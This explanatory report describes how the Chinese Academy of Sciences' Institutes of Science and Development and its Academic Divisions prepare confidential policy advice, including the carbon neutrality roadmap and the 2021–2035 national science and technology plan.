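# Advisory reports from the CAS Institutes of Science and Development to China's central leadership

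## CASISD and how internal reports reach China's leaders

The Institutes of Science and Development (CASISD) is the policy research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), a state research body under the State Council, China's cabinet. Its staff work in Beijing on science and technology strategy, innovation policy, sustainable development and forecasting. They publish bulletins, books and annual reports, and they also write for the officials and Communist Party leaders who decide national policy. Advice often reaches these leaders as an internal report (*neican* or *yaobao*), a short, non-public paper that officials select, edit and pass upward. A leader who reads one may write a comment on it, known as a written instruction (*pishi*), which can prompt whole ministries to act.

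Because the reports are confidential, outsiders know much more about the general system than about CASISD's part in it. Scholars have reconstructed the system from interviews and Party journals, and CAS and CASISD have published accounts of their own history and mission, but none of these sources traces a single CASISD report from its author to a leader.

Advising the state is only one of the jobs of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS). Its departmental accounts for 2025 (*2025年度部门决算*) list 107 research institutes and an income of about 135 billion yuan, about 58 billion of it from the central budget. The accounts open with a list of CAS's official duties. The seventh is to carry out strategic research and assessment and to advise the Party and the state on major decisions. The ninth concerns the Academic Divisions (CASAD), through which the elected members of CAS advise the state. The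 Divisions date from 1 June 1955, according to CASAD's *History* (2024). The last duty is to complete any other tasks assigned by the Party centre, the State Council or the Central Science and Technology Commission.

CASISD takes part in both kinds of advisory work. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Center for Carbon Neutrality Strategy* (2022), a page about one of the institute's research centres, defines CASISD as the research organisation that supports the Academic Divisions and as the platform on which CAS brings its think tank work together.

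### Origins and oversight

CAS was doing strategy research long before CASISD existed. In *中国科学院开展科技战略研究的组织机构演进*, a history based on archives and policy documents, Li (2026) found that the academy had created a succession of dedicated bodies for this research as the state's needs changed. CASISD's direct predecessor was the CAS Institute of Policy and Management.

In July 2013 Xi Jinping visited the academy and, according to CASISD's account of its own history, urged it to "take the lead" in building a high-end national think tank for science and technology. That November the Central Committee called for a new type of Chinese think tank and a regular system of policy consultation. Wu Xiaohua, vice-president of a research academy under China's planning ministry, describes how the programme began in *从国家高端智库建设谈高端科普智库建设* (2021). In January 2015 the general offices of the Central Committee and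 the State Council announced a plan for national high-end think tanks in a joint document. A Party leading group on reform approved the pilot scheme on 9 November, and it opened in December with 25 institutions.

CAS was among the 25, and one of ten comprehensive research institutions in the group directly under the Party centre, the State Council or the Central Military Commission. In January 2016 the academy's leaders decided to build CASISD from the Institute of Policy and Management and bring in researchers from other CAS institutes. They made it a separate legal entity rather than an office of the academy. The state office that controls posts in public bodies approved the institute and its staffing in October 2016.

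CAS thus holds the place in the national programme, and CASISD does much of the associated work. In an interview with the academy's *Bulletin* (Pan 2017, *加强智库建设 推进国家治理体系和治理能力现代化*), Pan Jiaofeng, CASISD's first director, called the institute an important "outlet" for the academy's role as a national high-end think tank.

The Party's Publicity Department leads the pilot programme, as Wu describes it, and the national planning office for philosophy and social sciences runs it from day to day. A Council of National High-end Think Tanks deliberates on the programme and assesses its members. The central budget pays members a special grant through the National Social Science Fund, on unusually loose terms. They may spend it on hiring and bonuses, no category of spending has a percentage ceiling, and the rules list only prohibited uses. It is unclear how much of this money reaches CASISD. The academy's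 accounts for 2025 show only 390,000 yuan of income from social science funds for all its institutes together, so any larger grant would have to appear under another heading. The programme's membership fell to 24 in 2018, when two of the founding institutions merged, and rose to 29 in March 2020.

Pan wanted think tanks to keep a "third-party" character. He argued that policy research offices inside government answer directly to decision-makers and are busy with the problems of the day. In his view, a think tank should stay close enough to officials to know what they need and far enough away to reach its own findings. The arrangements Wu describes give a think tank some distance from the ministry whose policy it examines, but none from the Party, whose own department leads the programme.

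In 2025 the academy received a new title. It had long been called the "national science think tank" (国家科学思想库), and the *Bulletin* still used that phrase when it interviewed Pan in 2017. The accounts for 2025 use "national science and technology think tank" (国家科学技术思想库). CAS treats the change as an official designation, but its announcement *CAS Releases Think Tank Outputs in Beijing* (2026) does not identify the authority that made it. The announcement covers a press conference on 9 July 2026, where CAS presented its first major outputs under the new title. The Academic Divisions led that effort through four committees, responsible for policy consultation, academic work, scientific culture and public engagement. Three of these fields have little to do with confidential advice, and the announcement does not mention CASISD. However, according to a notice on CASISD's home page, the institute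 met the CAS bureau that serves the Academic Divisions in April 2025 to advance the academy's plan for a high-level science and technology think tank by 2030.

### The path of an internal report

*Dig Deep and Reach Wide*, by the political scientist Taotao Zhao (2022), gives the fullest description of the reporting system and dates it to January 1985. Since 1949 local governments had communicated with Beijing mainly through requests for approval before key decisions, reports of emergencies and annual reviews. Once market reform began, the centre needed more regular information about economic and social change. Wang Zhaoguo, then head of the Central Committee General Office, set up a second network alongside the old one. Provincial Party offices, the Xinhua news agency and "direct report points" send it information daily. The direct report points are selected local Party offices, state enterprises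 and other institutions that report directly to the General Office.

Outside academics had almost no access to this network until the early 2010s. By then, Zhao argues, the leadership had become dissatisfied with its own sources, because local governments obstructed reports about local problems and the ministries' research institutes tended to favour their ministries' interests. Scholars seemed more impartial and had better methods.

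Zhao interviewed 18 people recruited through personal contacts and recommendations: six officials who compiled reports in city and provincial Party offices, nine scholars and three university administrators. None of them worked in the Central Committee General Office. The account is therefore strongest on how reports are solicited and written, and it relies more on earlier scholarship and official journals for what happens to them in Beijing.

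According to Pan, a CAS report can begin with a scientific question from the government, which the academy answers as the specialist body in the field, or with a matter the think tank raises unprompted. He valued unprompted work highly and called its purpose "reserve", meaning research done early on problems that are not yet pressing, so that an answer is ready when they become so. According to Wu, the programme's rules also provide for a mechanism to link the supply of research with the demand for it, which suggests that requests come fairly regularly.

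Elsewhere in the system, requests for internal reports can be quite casual. One scholar told Zhao that a ministry had asked in 2013 for a 3,000-word version of one of the scholar's books. The scholar was busy and told the ministry to write it itself, not realising that the request was for an internal report.

Authors who choose their own subject still have to guess what leaders want to read. Zhao found that the General Office takes only topics that top leaders favour and that seem practical and urgent, a much narrower range than academic research covers. *智库咨政报告的选型方向、选题策略与萃取路径* (Zhou, 2024) sorts think tanks' advisory reports into nine classes and 36 sub-classes and offers 12 strategies for picking a subject. Zhou drew these from successful practice across Chinese think tanks, so they are only a guide to what a competent author at CASISD might do.

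A typical internal report runs to about 6,000 words (presumably Chinese characters), while the national office for philosophy and social sciences asks for research reports of around 150,000 words. The internal report has three parts: a brief introduction to the issue, proposed solutions, and the names of the bodies that should act. It has to explain what has happened and what officials should do about it. It needs no literature review or theoretical framework and, in Zhao's account, no supporting evidence or in-depth analysis. Because it is secret, it can be franker than a public paper, within limits. One interviewee said that local officials resent having their problems pointed out to Beijing and may suggest leaving certain issues alone.

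CASISD has its own research procedure, called DIIS after the stages a project is meant to pass through (data, information, intelligence and solution). Pan and his team spent two years developing it and published it as a book in June 2019. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Top Chinese Science Think Tank Proposes New Ways* (2019) presents it as a cube whose three axes are the orientation of the research, its process and its methods. A researcher finds the place on the cube that matches the task and sees which tools are suitable. Someone interpreting data for a general analysis would find patent mapping, utility functions and the analytic hierarchy process, a technique for ranking options by comparing them in pairs. Someone drafting a solution in an evidence-oriented project would put feasibility, reliability and rigour first. This is a prescribed method rather than a record of how CASISD's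 authors wrote any particular report, and its many categories may suit a long study better than a paper of a few thousand words.

Submission is the most important step for CASISD, but the evidence for it is thin. Zhao writes that the 25 national high-end think tanks report directly to the Central Committee General Office, citing one interview with a scholar at one of the 25, identified as Subject G. The scholar said the provincial government had asked several times for internal reports, but the think tank rarely supplied any because "we primarily serve" the General Office. *Does academic opinion matter*, a shorter article by Zhao and Ke Xiao in Melbourne Asia Review, repeats the claim but relies on the same scholar, so it is not independent evidence. Zhao does not identify the think tank. The interview took place in Guangdong, and CASISD's offices are in Beijing, so Subject G may well have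 worked at a different think tank.

The claim that CASISD's reports go straight to the General Office is therefore an inference, though a fairly good one. CAS was a founding member of the programme, all the members had the same overseer, and Zhao found that the patrons of new think tanks gave them a reporting channel from the start. But CAS is a large state body with its own standing with the leadership, so CASISD could instead give its papers to the academy's headquarters, which would send them on under the academy's name. Zhao's interviews do not rule this out.

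The route to the State Council is even less clear. Its general office also accepts internal reports, and Zhao mentions research institutions that reward their staff when either general office takes a paper. CAS is under the State Council and must carry out the tasks it assigns. Pan's biography, printed with his 2017 interview, credits him with organising a third-party evaluation of how well officials had carried out State Council policies, but it doesn't give the date or name the recipient of the results. Pan also described a newer channel. On 6 February 2017 the Party's leading group on reform approved a national advisory committee on science and technology decisions, which was to serve the central leadership directly. He welcomed it as a breakthrough but did not say whether or how CASISD would supply it with reports. CASISD's work probably reaches the State Council by some formal route,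 but none of these sources describes it.

CASISD's own staff have written as if access to decision-makers still had to be won. In 2017 Pan listed open channels to decision-making departments among the things a think tank needed, and complained that much of the earlier advice had reached officials without any set procedure and in too academic a form to be useful. In a later article, *科技期刊发挥科技战略咨询作用*, Wen, Wu and Yang, two of whom also work at CASISD, urged science journals that do advisory work to open more routes to these departments. Journals have less standing than a national think tank, so the article is weak evidence about CASISD itself.

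CASISD does not advertise the names of any internal series, which would help outsiders trace its reports. Its website menu lists monthly bulletins, annual reports, medium- and long-term studies, special reports and books. Two of the bulletins are named, *科技前沿快报* on the frontiers of science and technology and *科技政策与咨询快报* on science policy and advice, and both are public. CAS does have one named line of advice, the "Consultation Proposals from CAS Members" that it promoted at the July 2026 press conference, but it belongs to the Academic Divisions.

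Staff at the General Office select reports from each day's submissions, edit them and compile them into internal journals, which circulate among the leaders responsible for the subject. Melbourne Asia Review gives the titles of two of these classified journals in English, *General Office Newsletter* and *Internal Reference*. Leaders therefore receive an edited version that may differ a good deal from the author's text. The author has little means of knowing whether it does, since communication between officials and scholars is mostly one-way. An official who compiled such material told Zhao that the General Office receives tens of thousands of reports a year and that Xi writes instructions on a few hundred.

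A written instruction is a leader's comment on the report itself. Because authority in China is so concentrated at the top, the bodies concerned are expected to act on the instruction promptly, and ministries may send people to investigate the problem on the spot. The response depends heavily on the wording. One scholar in Zhao's study had received two instructions. In the first, a leader asked for the report to go to a named comrade and told a particular department to deal with the matter. Ministries responded at once, and an investigation soon followed. In the second, which had little effect, a leader asked only that the relevant departments study the report. A report can also pass every earlier stage and appear in an internal journal without receiving a comment from anyone.

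The text of an instruction is classified. It was reportedly easier to obtain in the early 2010s, until several scholars posted online the comments they had received and the authorities restricted access. Outsiders therefore usually learn of an instruction on a CASISD report only when the institute, the academy or an official mentions it.

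## The Academic Divisions' reports and the carbon neutrality study

CASISD supports the Academic Divisions, which comprise all the members of CAS, scientists elected for life. The Divisions have been the state's highest advisory body on science and technology since January 1984, long before CASISD received its own mandate to advise the state.

The Academic Divisions lost a good deal of power when they became advisers to the state. Wang Yangzong (2025), who directs the academy's centre for research on its own history, describes the change in *试谈中国科学院学部的初心使命及其历史贡献*. Under a charter adopted in 1981, the general assembly of the Divisions was the highest decision-making body in CAS. It elected a presidium of 29 members, which chose the academy's president. In December 1981 the leaders of the State Council asked CAS to rethink its direction so that research would serve the economy, and in 1983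 two teams of central investigators recommended changes to how the academy was run. Fang Yi, speaking for the central leadership, told the next assembly that it would now advise the state instead of governing the academy.

Wang regrets much of this. Afterwards, CAS had no top-level academic committee until 2013, and he argues that the Divisions lost their direct links with CAS headquarters and research institutes. They now have to gather a team from elsewhere for each large study, which is probably why they need an institute like CASISD to support them.

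### Projects and signed proposals

The Divisions give most of their advice in two forms. A consulting project (*zixun xiangmu*) is research with a leader, a team and a final report. A members' proposal (*yuanshi jianyi*) is a recommendation that members put forward under their own names, and it may not need a research team. CASAD's *Consultation and Evaluation*, a short list of the Divisions' advisory duties, separates projects the Divisions arrange themselves from tasks others entrust to them. The Divisions, rather than the government, may therefore have commissioned a given project.

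The best-known advice came as signed proposals. In 1981, 89 members asked the Party centre and the State Council for a national fund to support basic research. CAS set up a fund the following year, and in 1986 the State Council turned it into the National Natural Science Foundation. On 3 March 1986, four members wrote to Deng Xiaoping about the need to keep up with strategic technologies abroad, and the government responded with the "863" high-technology programme. In April 1992, six members proposed an academy of engineering, which others had suggested several times since the Divisions resumed work in 1979. The Chinese Academy of Engineering opened in June 1994. CAS repeatedly cites these three cases, so they are a poor guide to what happens to an ordinary proposal.

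Rao Zihe, who chairs the Divisions' consulting committee, told the academy's *Bulletin* that consulting projects started in 1986 (*建设战略人才力量 传承“求真”科学精神*, 2025). In *中国科学院向科技智库演变的重要转折点* (2026), Fang Yibing, Li Xue and Lü Qing used archives to study the first batch, which the Division of Technological Sciences organised. They concluded that these projects were closer to the work of a modern think tank than the Divisions' earlier advice was, both in how the teams worked and in how they influenced decisions. They also found that the reports had helped national reform and development. All three work at CAS bodies, and Li works in the office that administers the Divisions.

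In 1995 the presidium of the Divisions created the Consultation and Evaluation Committee, which Rao now chairs, to oversee the work. Successive committees have written rules for managing projects. Wang counts nearly 400 consulting reports and proposals over roughly the past ten years, or about 40 a year. This is tiny compared with the total the Central Committee General Office receives.

### From topic to submission

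Topics come from both higher bodies and the Divisions. As Rao describes the system, the presidium and the consulting committee plan the whole programme, and each Division's standing committee selects topics, organises the work and checks the results. CASISD and similar bodies provide support and bring the findings together. Rao wants the Divisions to concentrate on large topics and large results, which suggests he thinks they have spread their effort too widely.

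According to the Divisions' website, *中国科学院学部*, the Bureau of Academic Divisions handles daily business for the presidium and the committees and organises the consulting projects. It also houses the office of the academy's think tank council.

In April 2017, for example, the Divisions asked Rao to lead a study of how China manages and allocates money for basic research. His team used questionnaires, site visits, case studies and comparisons with other countries. A summary appears in *中国科学院院士咨询建议·第十九辑* (2026), the nineteenth volume in a series of members' advice.

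The team found that recent reforms had formally given scientists more control over their grants, but auditors and inspectors often refused to recognise institutions' own spending rules, and some universities and institutes had stricter paperwork requirements than the government. The team also warned that researchers depended too heavily on grants for their personal income, which encouraged them to pursue many projects at once and could lead to misconduct. Of the people surveyed, 56.6% thought the government spent too little on basic research. Between 2011 and 2016, basic research made up an average of 17.07% of the central government's science spending, compared with 22.92% of US federal spending on research and development.

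The published paper fits all of this, with recommendations, into about four pages. Dozens of members and outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred, may have discussed a paper before publication. Rao told the academy's newspaper, China Science Daily, that the outcome is a consensus and not anyone's personal opinion, which he thinks makes it more credible. The need for consensus could also push a team towards recommendations that nobody objects to, and Rao does not explain how the committee deals with members who disagree.

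Submission is the least documented step. Wang writes that the reports have received attention from ministries and from leaders of the Party centre and the State Council. He adds that the state sometimes asks the Divisions for their views when it prepares major decisions or laws on science. He does not say which office receives a finished report, so this information is missing from the Divisions' papers, as it is from CASISD's.

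### The carbon neutrality roadmap

In September 2020 China pledged to peak its carbon dioxide emissions before 2030 and reach carbon neutrality, or net zero emissions, before 2060. The pledge did not include a detailed plan for meeting these targets. In *事关国计民生*, a front-page article in China Science Daily, Gan Xiao (2026) describes how CAS responded.

The academy's Party leadership decided that CAS should give the Party centre and the State Council systematic advice on the science and technology involved. Gan mentions no request from either, so CAS seems to have acted on its own initiative. At the end of 2020 the Divisions launched a major consulting project, the Study on a Framework Roadmap for China's Carbon Neutrality (中国碳中和框架路线图研究). Division members Ding Zhongli, Zhang Tao (then a vice-president of CAS) and Gao Hongjun led it.

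More than a hundred members and experts took part. The team drew on the relevant CAS institutes and recruited from Peking University, Tsinghua University, other universities and industry. Zhang called the study the largest consulting project he had experienced. The team completed its report in November 2021, about fourteen months after the pledge.

Zhang listed the questions he thought needed study: what scientific path would take China to the goal, which measures mattered most, and how to divide the work into stages. According to Gan, the report explained in detail how the country could reach neutrality step by step and gave specific technical routes. Gan does not list the recommendations, so the article includes no target for any stage and no ranking of technologies.

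In September 2022 the team published a book based on the project's results, *碳中和：逻辑体系与技术需求* (Carbon Neutrality: Logical System and Technological Needs). Gan reports that it was read well beyond the usual specialists and became a reference for government, industry and researchers. Gan does not say how closely the book follows the November 2021 report, so it is a reasonable guide to the team's general argument, but its proposals may not all have gone to the leadership in the same form.

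Zhang, one of the project's leaders, said the work had provided an important reference for national development and the carbon strategy. Gan does not name any official who received the report or any policy that changed because of it.

Gan does not mention CASISD or its Center for Carbon Neutrality Strategy either, and Rao's interview does not connect the institute with the study. The institute might have helped, since supporting the Divisions is part of its job and the project called on CAS institutes generally, but the center's name is not evidence that it did.

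### What CASISD contributes

CASISD's general role is easier to establish. According to Rao, the Divisions lead, the members are at the core, the other CAS institutes supply specialist knowledge, and CASISD combines the results. In 2024, CAS drew up its think tank plan for 2030. CASISD and the Bureau of Academic Divisions met to discuss the plan on 15 April 2025. The bureau's director, Wang Dujin, attended, and CASISD made the meeting the lead item on its home page. Neither Rao nor the home page identifies which CASISD departments support the Divisions.

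The 2025 sustainable development report (*2025可持续发展报告*) is a more concrete example. According to Feng Lifei's China Science Daily article *聚智擘画“永续蓝图”* (2026), the standing committees of the Divisions for life sciences and medicine and for earth sciences led the work. Members and experts they recruited wrote the first half, which covers recent research in fields such as metabolic biology, geothermal energy storage, the carbon cycle on land and carbon removal by the oceans.

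CASISD's sustainable development team wrote the second half with the academy's information centre for life sciences in Shanghai. They reviewed developments in China and abroad on seven subjects, including climate change, biodiversity, pollution and low-carbon policy. They also assessed green development worldwide and in countries of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, using methods that an earlier CAS research group devised.

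The members judged the state of the science, while CASISD and the Shanghai centre tracked policy and measured progress. The same arrangement might suit a confidential project, where eminent scientists would need someone to compare foreign policies and assemble data. But this report was public, and the two Divisions may organise their internal work differently.

The series, which goes back to 1999, also has an older connection with carbon policy. According to Feng, its research on a low-carbon path for China identified three inverted-U curves, in which carbon emissions rise, peak and then fall. Feng calls this finding one of the theoretical foundations of China's later carbon targets. The claim comes from the academy's own newspaper, without a supporting government document, and concerns the report series, not the roadmap study.

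### What becomes public

Some of the Divisions' advice reaches the public, often years later. In 2009, CAS began publishing annual collections of consulting reports and members' proposals under the title *中国科学家思想录* (roughly, The Thought of Chinese Scientists), and sixteen volumes appeared under that name. In 2026, the academy renamed the collections *中国科学院院士咨询建议* (Consultation Proposals from CAS Members) and made them the main product of the policy advice series it presented in July.

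Volume 19 contains 33 papers, most of them four to ten pages long. The preface is dated June 2026, but the opening paper comes from the consulting reports of 2020, and several others deal with that year's public health emergency. Members wrote about subjects as varied as graphene, flood control, assisted reproduction, traditional village buildings and heavy metals in farmland. A few subjects are surprisingly sensitive for a public book, including a satellite system for real-time surveillance and China's competition with the United States in science.

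The opening paper, on technology for financial supervision, is a good example of such advice. The mathematician Peng Shige and his colleagues argue that financial companies have adopted new technology faster than the officials who supervise them. Different regulators watch different parts of the industry and do not share data, while local authorities depend on technical help from large companies such as Ant Financial, which they are also supposed to regulate. The central bank and the banking regulator had also cut their budgets for electronic systems by 30% in a single year.

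Peng's group proposes a new committee under the State Council's financial stability body and lists the ministries and agencies that should join it. This fits Zhao's description of internal reports as naming the bodies that should act, but the paper contains more figures than Zhao's account suggests. It also recommends places for CAS on the new committee and in the pilot schemes, so the academy's scientists were in effect advising the government to use the academy more.

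The printed text may differ from what officials read. According to a note, the paper was "selected from" the 2020 consulting reports, and the editors added explanations, such as one about a later change in Ant Financial's name. They do not say whether they removed anything. The volumes are therefore good evidence of the subjects and style of the Divisions' advice but weaker evidence of its exact wording.

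### Advice on artificial intelligence

In April 2026 the Divisions published *人工智能赋能科学研究：人工智能学科体系*, a book on how artificial intelligence (AI) is changing scientific research. By Gan's account, nearly 300 members and experts from different disciplines worked on it, a larger team than for the carbon study. The book proposes a framework for AI as a discipline that covers the whole process of scientific discovery, and examines what AI could do in ten fields, including particle and nuclear physics, chemistry and materials science.

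Gan's examples include materials scientists using AI to design a material from the properties they want, and a robot chemist that can run experiments in a fully automated loop. The book is the general report of a larger series on AI and research, and the Divisions planned to release the volumes on individual subjects from the second half of 2026.

It is meant to help China plan for AI-driven research. Gan lists government managers, scientists, teachers, students and the public among the intended readers. Gan does not mention an internal report on the same subject, but there may well have been one. The preface to volume 19 lists the Divisions' early planning for AI in the scientific disciplines among their notable advice, alongside the carbon roadmap. Both texts deal with how to make good use of AI in science.

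None of the 33 titles in volume 19 deals with the dangers of AI or how the state should govern it. Peng's paper comes closest. He and his colleagues see AI as one of the technologies reshaping finance, but they are worried about financial risk and want regulators to use more AI themselves. Wang says the Divisions have held a yearly seminar on the ethics of science and technology since 2011, but does not say whether it has covered AI. In April 2025, CASISD's home page carried a headline about the use of AI in think tank research.

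None of these sources documents advice from CASISD or the Divisions to the leadership on AI risk or governance, but this is only weak evidence that they have given none. Volume 19 appears to cover 2020, when the subject was less prominent. Volumes 20, 22 and 23 open with the same preface and presumably cover later years, so they are more likely to contain such advice. If CAS continues to publish with a delay of about six years, a proposal on AI that its members sent to the leadership in 2026 would not be published until about 2032.

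## The 2021–2035 national science and technology plan

The medium- and long-term plan for science and technology sets goals for research as a whole over about fifteen years and determines which fields and large projects the state will favour.

As Cao, Suttmeier and Simon explained in *China's 15-year science and technology plan* (2006), the previous plan, for 2006–2020, committed China to becoming an "innovation-oriented society" by 2020 and a world leader in science by 2050, largely by developing technology at home. It also set a target of spending 2.5% of GDP on research by 2020 and selected 16 large engineering programmes, including one for passenger aircraft.

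Five-year plans turn these long-term goals into shorter-term tasks. China has one for the whole economy and a separate one for science. The State Council's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for S&T Innovation* (2016) was based partly on the long-term plan then in force.

CAS traces its role in planning to the plan for 1956–1967. In the preface to *中国学科及前沿领域2035发展战略总论*, by Zheng, Du and colleagues (2023), leaders from CAS and the National Natural Science Foundation credit the newly founded Academic Divisions with bringing together experts from across the country to write the 1956–1967 plan. They also credit that plan with making China's nuclear weapons and first satellite possible.

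### How the ministry prepared the plan

*China's Roadmap to Becoming a Science, Technology, and Innovation Great Power* (Cheung, Naughton and Hagt, 2022) reconstructs the preparation of the 2021–2035 plan from official notices and press reports, without access to the plan itself. An office of the US Air Force funded the work.

At the end of August 2018, CAS set up eight specialised committees to study areas the plan would cover. On 5 September, a central leading group on science reform, chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He, discussed proposals from the Ministry of Science and Technology and told state agencies to begin urgent preparations. The ministry led the work from then on, together with 27 ministries and state commissions and the State Council's general office.

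Officials narrowed 50 research directions to 30 topics, including reactor safety, network security, space technology, cancer immunotherapy and urban development. In July 2019 thousands of experts took part in a week-long seminar on this research. Cheung and colleagues date the main research phase from March to December 2019. Drafting, review and approval were to run from October 2019 to the end of 2020, so officials began writing before the research was complete. The COVID-19 pandemic then disrupted the schedule.

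On 30 September 2019 the ministry invited outside institutions to study major questions for the plan. The research office of Northwest A&F University (科学技术发展研究院) forwarded the terms to its departments the same day in *转发科技部《2021—2035年国家中长期科技发展规划面向社会征集研究单位开展重大问题研究公告》的通知* (2019). Universities, research institutes, companies, industry associations and international organisations could apply. Each successful institution would receive about 100,000 yuan per task.

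Applications were due by 21 October, and the winners had to sign contracts by 10 November and submit a report by 31 January 2020. The ministry's planning department would own the results and choose some of the research leaders and their teams, based on how well they had done, to help write the plan.

The attached catalogue, *2021—2035年国家中长期科技发展规划重大问题研究目录*, lists 15 questions, most of them about policy rather than particular technologies. One is what prevents young scientists from developing and how the state should evaluate and reward them. Another is how China can do more original research, which the ministry calls going "from 0 to 1". A third is how AI, biotechnology and other new technologies affect ethics, law, security and employment. Others concern research ethics, small technology companies, intellectual property and China's place in global innovation networks.

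### Approval without publication

The government has not announced when it approved the plan. Cheung and colleagues inferred from the timetable that approval very likely came in the first half of 2021, around the time China adopted its 14th Five-Year Plan in March. Later statements fit this estimate only loosely. In June 2021 a department director at the ministry said that China would soon release the plan. The PRC Ministry of Science and Technology's *2022 Nationwide S&T Work Conference Convened in Beijing* (2022) lists the new long-term plan among those that officials had prepared during 2021. It also lists carrying out "S&T planning tasks" first among the jobs for 2022, which suggests that the plan was in force by then. 2021 is therefore a reasonable date for the plan's completion.

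The plan was still unpublished in July 2022. The Chinese Academy of Engineering referred to it in 2024 without quoting it. Even Chinese specialists seem to have expected a public version. Wan Jinbo, a researcher at CASISD, wrote in the People's Daily in July 2021 that the plan would shortly be released and implemented. Wan may not have known of a decision to withhold it, or the leadership may have made that decision later.

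Cheung and colleagues also counted Chinese news items about the plan. The number peaked at more than 4,000 in the second quarter of 2020 and fell below 800 in the third quarter of 2021. They took the decline as a sign that the authorities wanted less public attention while reconsidering publication. The last figure overstates the fall because the count stopped on 16 August, halfway through the quarter, but coverage had already dropped by about half between the end of 2020 and the start of 2021.

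The five-year plan for science also seems not to have been published. 科技导报's *2021年全国科技工作会议在北京召开* (2021) lists its release among the ministry's main tasks for 2021. A year later, the ministry said only that officials had prepared it. The State Council had published the previous five-year plan in 2016.

The closest public substitute is the short "2035 Vision" in the 14th Five-Year Plan, which covers the whole economy. It calls for major breakthroughs in core technologies and for China to reach the global frontier of innovation. These aims are too general to trace to any particular adviser.

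### CASISD's part in the research

CASISD won two of the 20 tasks the ministry awarded in November 2019. No other institution appears more than once in Cheung and colleagues' list of winners. The University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, another CAS body, won the task on intellectual property.

CASISD's first task in the catalogue was to analyse what a modern economy needs from science and propose how innovation could support it. The second covered the governance of science and innovation, including its present problems and ways to modernise it over fifteen years. Both subjects suit a science policy institute, and the second is close to Pan Jiaofeng's concern with how the state makes decisions. The ministry gave the question about the social effects of AI and biotechnology to Southeast University.

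CASISD did the work for the ministry's planning department, not directly for the State Council or the Party leadership. At the advertised rate, it received only about 200,000 yuan for both tasks. Its reports were due almost four months after drafting of the plan began and half a year after the large seminar on the main topics. That was too late to determine the plan's overall structure, but the reports could still have changed particular passages, especially on governance.

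The ministry had promised to recruit some of the research teams, so CASISD could have joined the drafting, but there is no public list of the teams chosen. CASISD may have been among them, since it won two tasks, which suggests that the reviewers thought well of its proposals. However, the ministry was going to judge the finished reports, which are not public either. Without the reports or the plan, outsiders cannot compare what CASISD recommended with what the government adopted.

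CASISD's staff may also have worked on the eight committees CAS created in 2018, or on the ministry's special study groups, one of which examined how the state should fund and manage research. Cheung and colleagues do not list the members of either. They name leading experts for seven of the 30 main topics, all of them scientists or engineers and none identified with CASISD. A policy institute would probably have had more to offer on funding and governance than on reactors or immunology.

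The decision belonged to the Party and state leadership. CASISD's documented role is limited to preparatory research. It may also have helped with drafting, but this is unconfirmed.

### Other advisers on the road to 2035

CASISD also worked on a much larger study of science to 2035, which CAS and the National Natural Science Foundation launched in 2019. The two bodies had done a similar study for 2011–2020, and in 2012 they agreed to do such studies regularly.

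The new study had 38 projects: one general study, 18 on established disciplines such as mathematics, and 19 on frontier fields such as quantum materials. More than 400 academicians and 3,000 other experts took part over more than three years. Bao Xinhe, co-head of the study's guidance group, told Feng Lifei of China Science Daily in July 2026 that the teams had surveyed scientific developments worldwide, sent questionnaires to people in many fields in China, and asked academicians to combine the results. They then revised the findings in repeated meetings, in some cases until the books went to press.

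CASISD was one of four teams that wrote the general volume, with groups from Xiamen University, the University of Science and Technology of China and a CAS institute in Shanghai. Zheng Lansun, a CAS member, led the project. The teams concluded that national needs and new technology now drive much of the change in scientific disciplines. They criticised Chinese science for dividing its disciplines too finely and training too few people who can work across them. They also found weaknesses in advanced instruments, research data and chemical reagents. Their recommendations include more attention to basic research and shared platforms for interdisciplinary work.

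The study and the national plan began at about the same time and both look ahead to 2035, but the preface to the study's general volume claims only that its leaders hoped it would support reform of the science foundation, the carrying out of the 14th Five-Year Plan, and national science policy. The preface is dated March 2023, well after the ministry said it had prepared the long-term plan. Some of the study's early findings may have reached the planners, but the plan also seems to have influenced the study. Zheng and colleagues used the national five-year plan and the medium- and long-term science plan to help choose their priority fields. The second of these was probably the new long-term plan, which would suggest that they knew at least some of its contents.

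*愿景驱动的中国工程科技2040发展战略研究* (2024), by a Chinese Academy of Engineering project team, claims more firmly that the academy's earlier studies of engineering to 2030 and 2035 gave advisory support for preparing the 2021–2035 plan and two five-year science plans, and for selecting major national research projects. The academy carried out these studies with the National Natural Science Foundation and begins a new one every five years.

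The engineers published their first articles on 2035 in 2017, before the ministry began work on the plan, and their main reports in 2019, during the plan's research phase. Planners could therefore have used their findings from the beginning, whereas CASISD's commissioned reports came near the end. However, the claim that the engineers' work influenced the plan comes from the academy itself, and its team does not identify any part of the plan that came from that work.

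The academy's next study, begun in 2021, looks ahead to 2040. The team combined economic forecasts with a two-round Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Most of the resulting article is about technologies China should develop, but the team also warned that AI could manipulate or threaten people. The team recommended governing such technologies while developing them.

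The National Science and Technology Advisory Commission had the most direct access to the leadership. It appears to be the body whose creation Pan welcomed in 2017. Coco Feng, in *China's top science and technology advisory commission emerges from the dark*, reported the first official acknowledgement of the commission's existence. According to Xinhua, a political meeting chaired by Xi Jinping had discussed one of its reports. By then the commission had operated for more than two years and advised the central leadership on national science planning, the pandemic, scientific talent and carbon neutrality.

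Xinhua did not say which national plan the commission had advised on. The 2021–2035 plan is an obvious candidate, and in January 2022 the science ministry said that the national advisory system for major science decisions had played an important role. The commission's members were unknown when Feng wrote, so CASISD could have been represented on it or supplied it with research, but no public evidence shows either.

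### The 15th Five-Year Plan

CASISD's researchers have written more openly about the current planning period. In *新时代中国科技强国建设的回顾与展望*, Wan (2025) called the next ten years a "critical decade" for China's aim of becoming a scientific power by 2035. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, covers the first half of that decade.

Pan and his CASISD colleague Liu Mingxi addressed the plan directly in a journal article, *China in the world's scientific and technological development* (2026), which set out the situation China faced and the tasks for the new period. They began with what they considered five main features of China's scientific progress since 2012. One was a move from following other countries towards leading them. Their examples included the AI company DeepSeek, whose models they praised for efficient design instead of sheer computing power, and China's first clinical trial of a brain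 implant that links to a computer.

Another feature was a shift from isolated breakthroughs to progress across whole industries. As evidence, Pan and Liu cited the chip industry's sales of about 1.43 trillion yuan in 2024, up 16.7% from 2023, and a forecast that China would have 28% of the world's capacity to make older types of chip in 2025. These figures are better evidence of growth in established production than of success with the most advanced chips.

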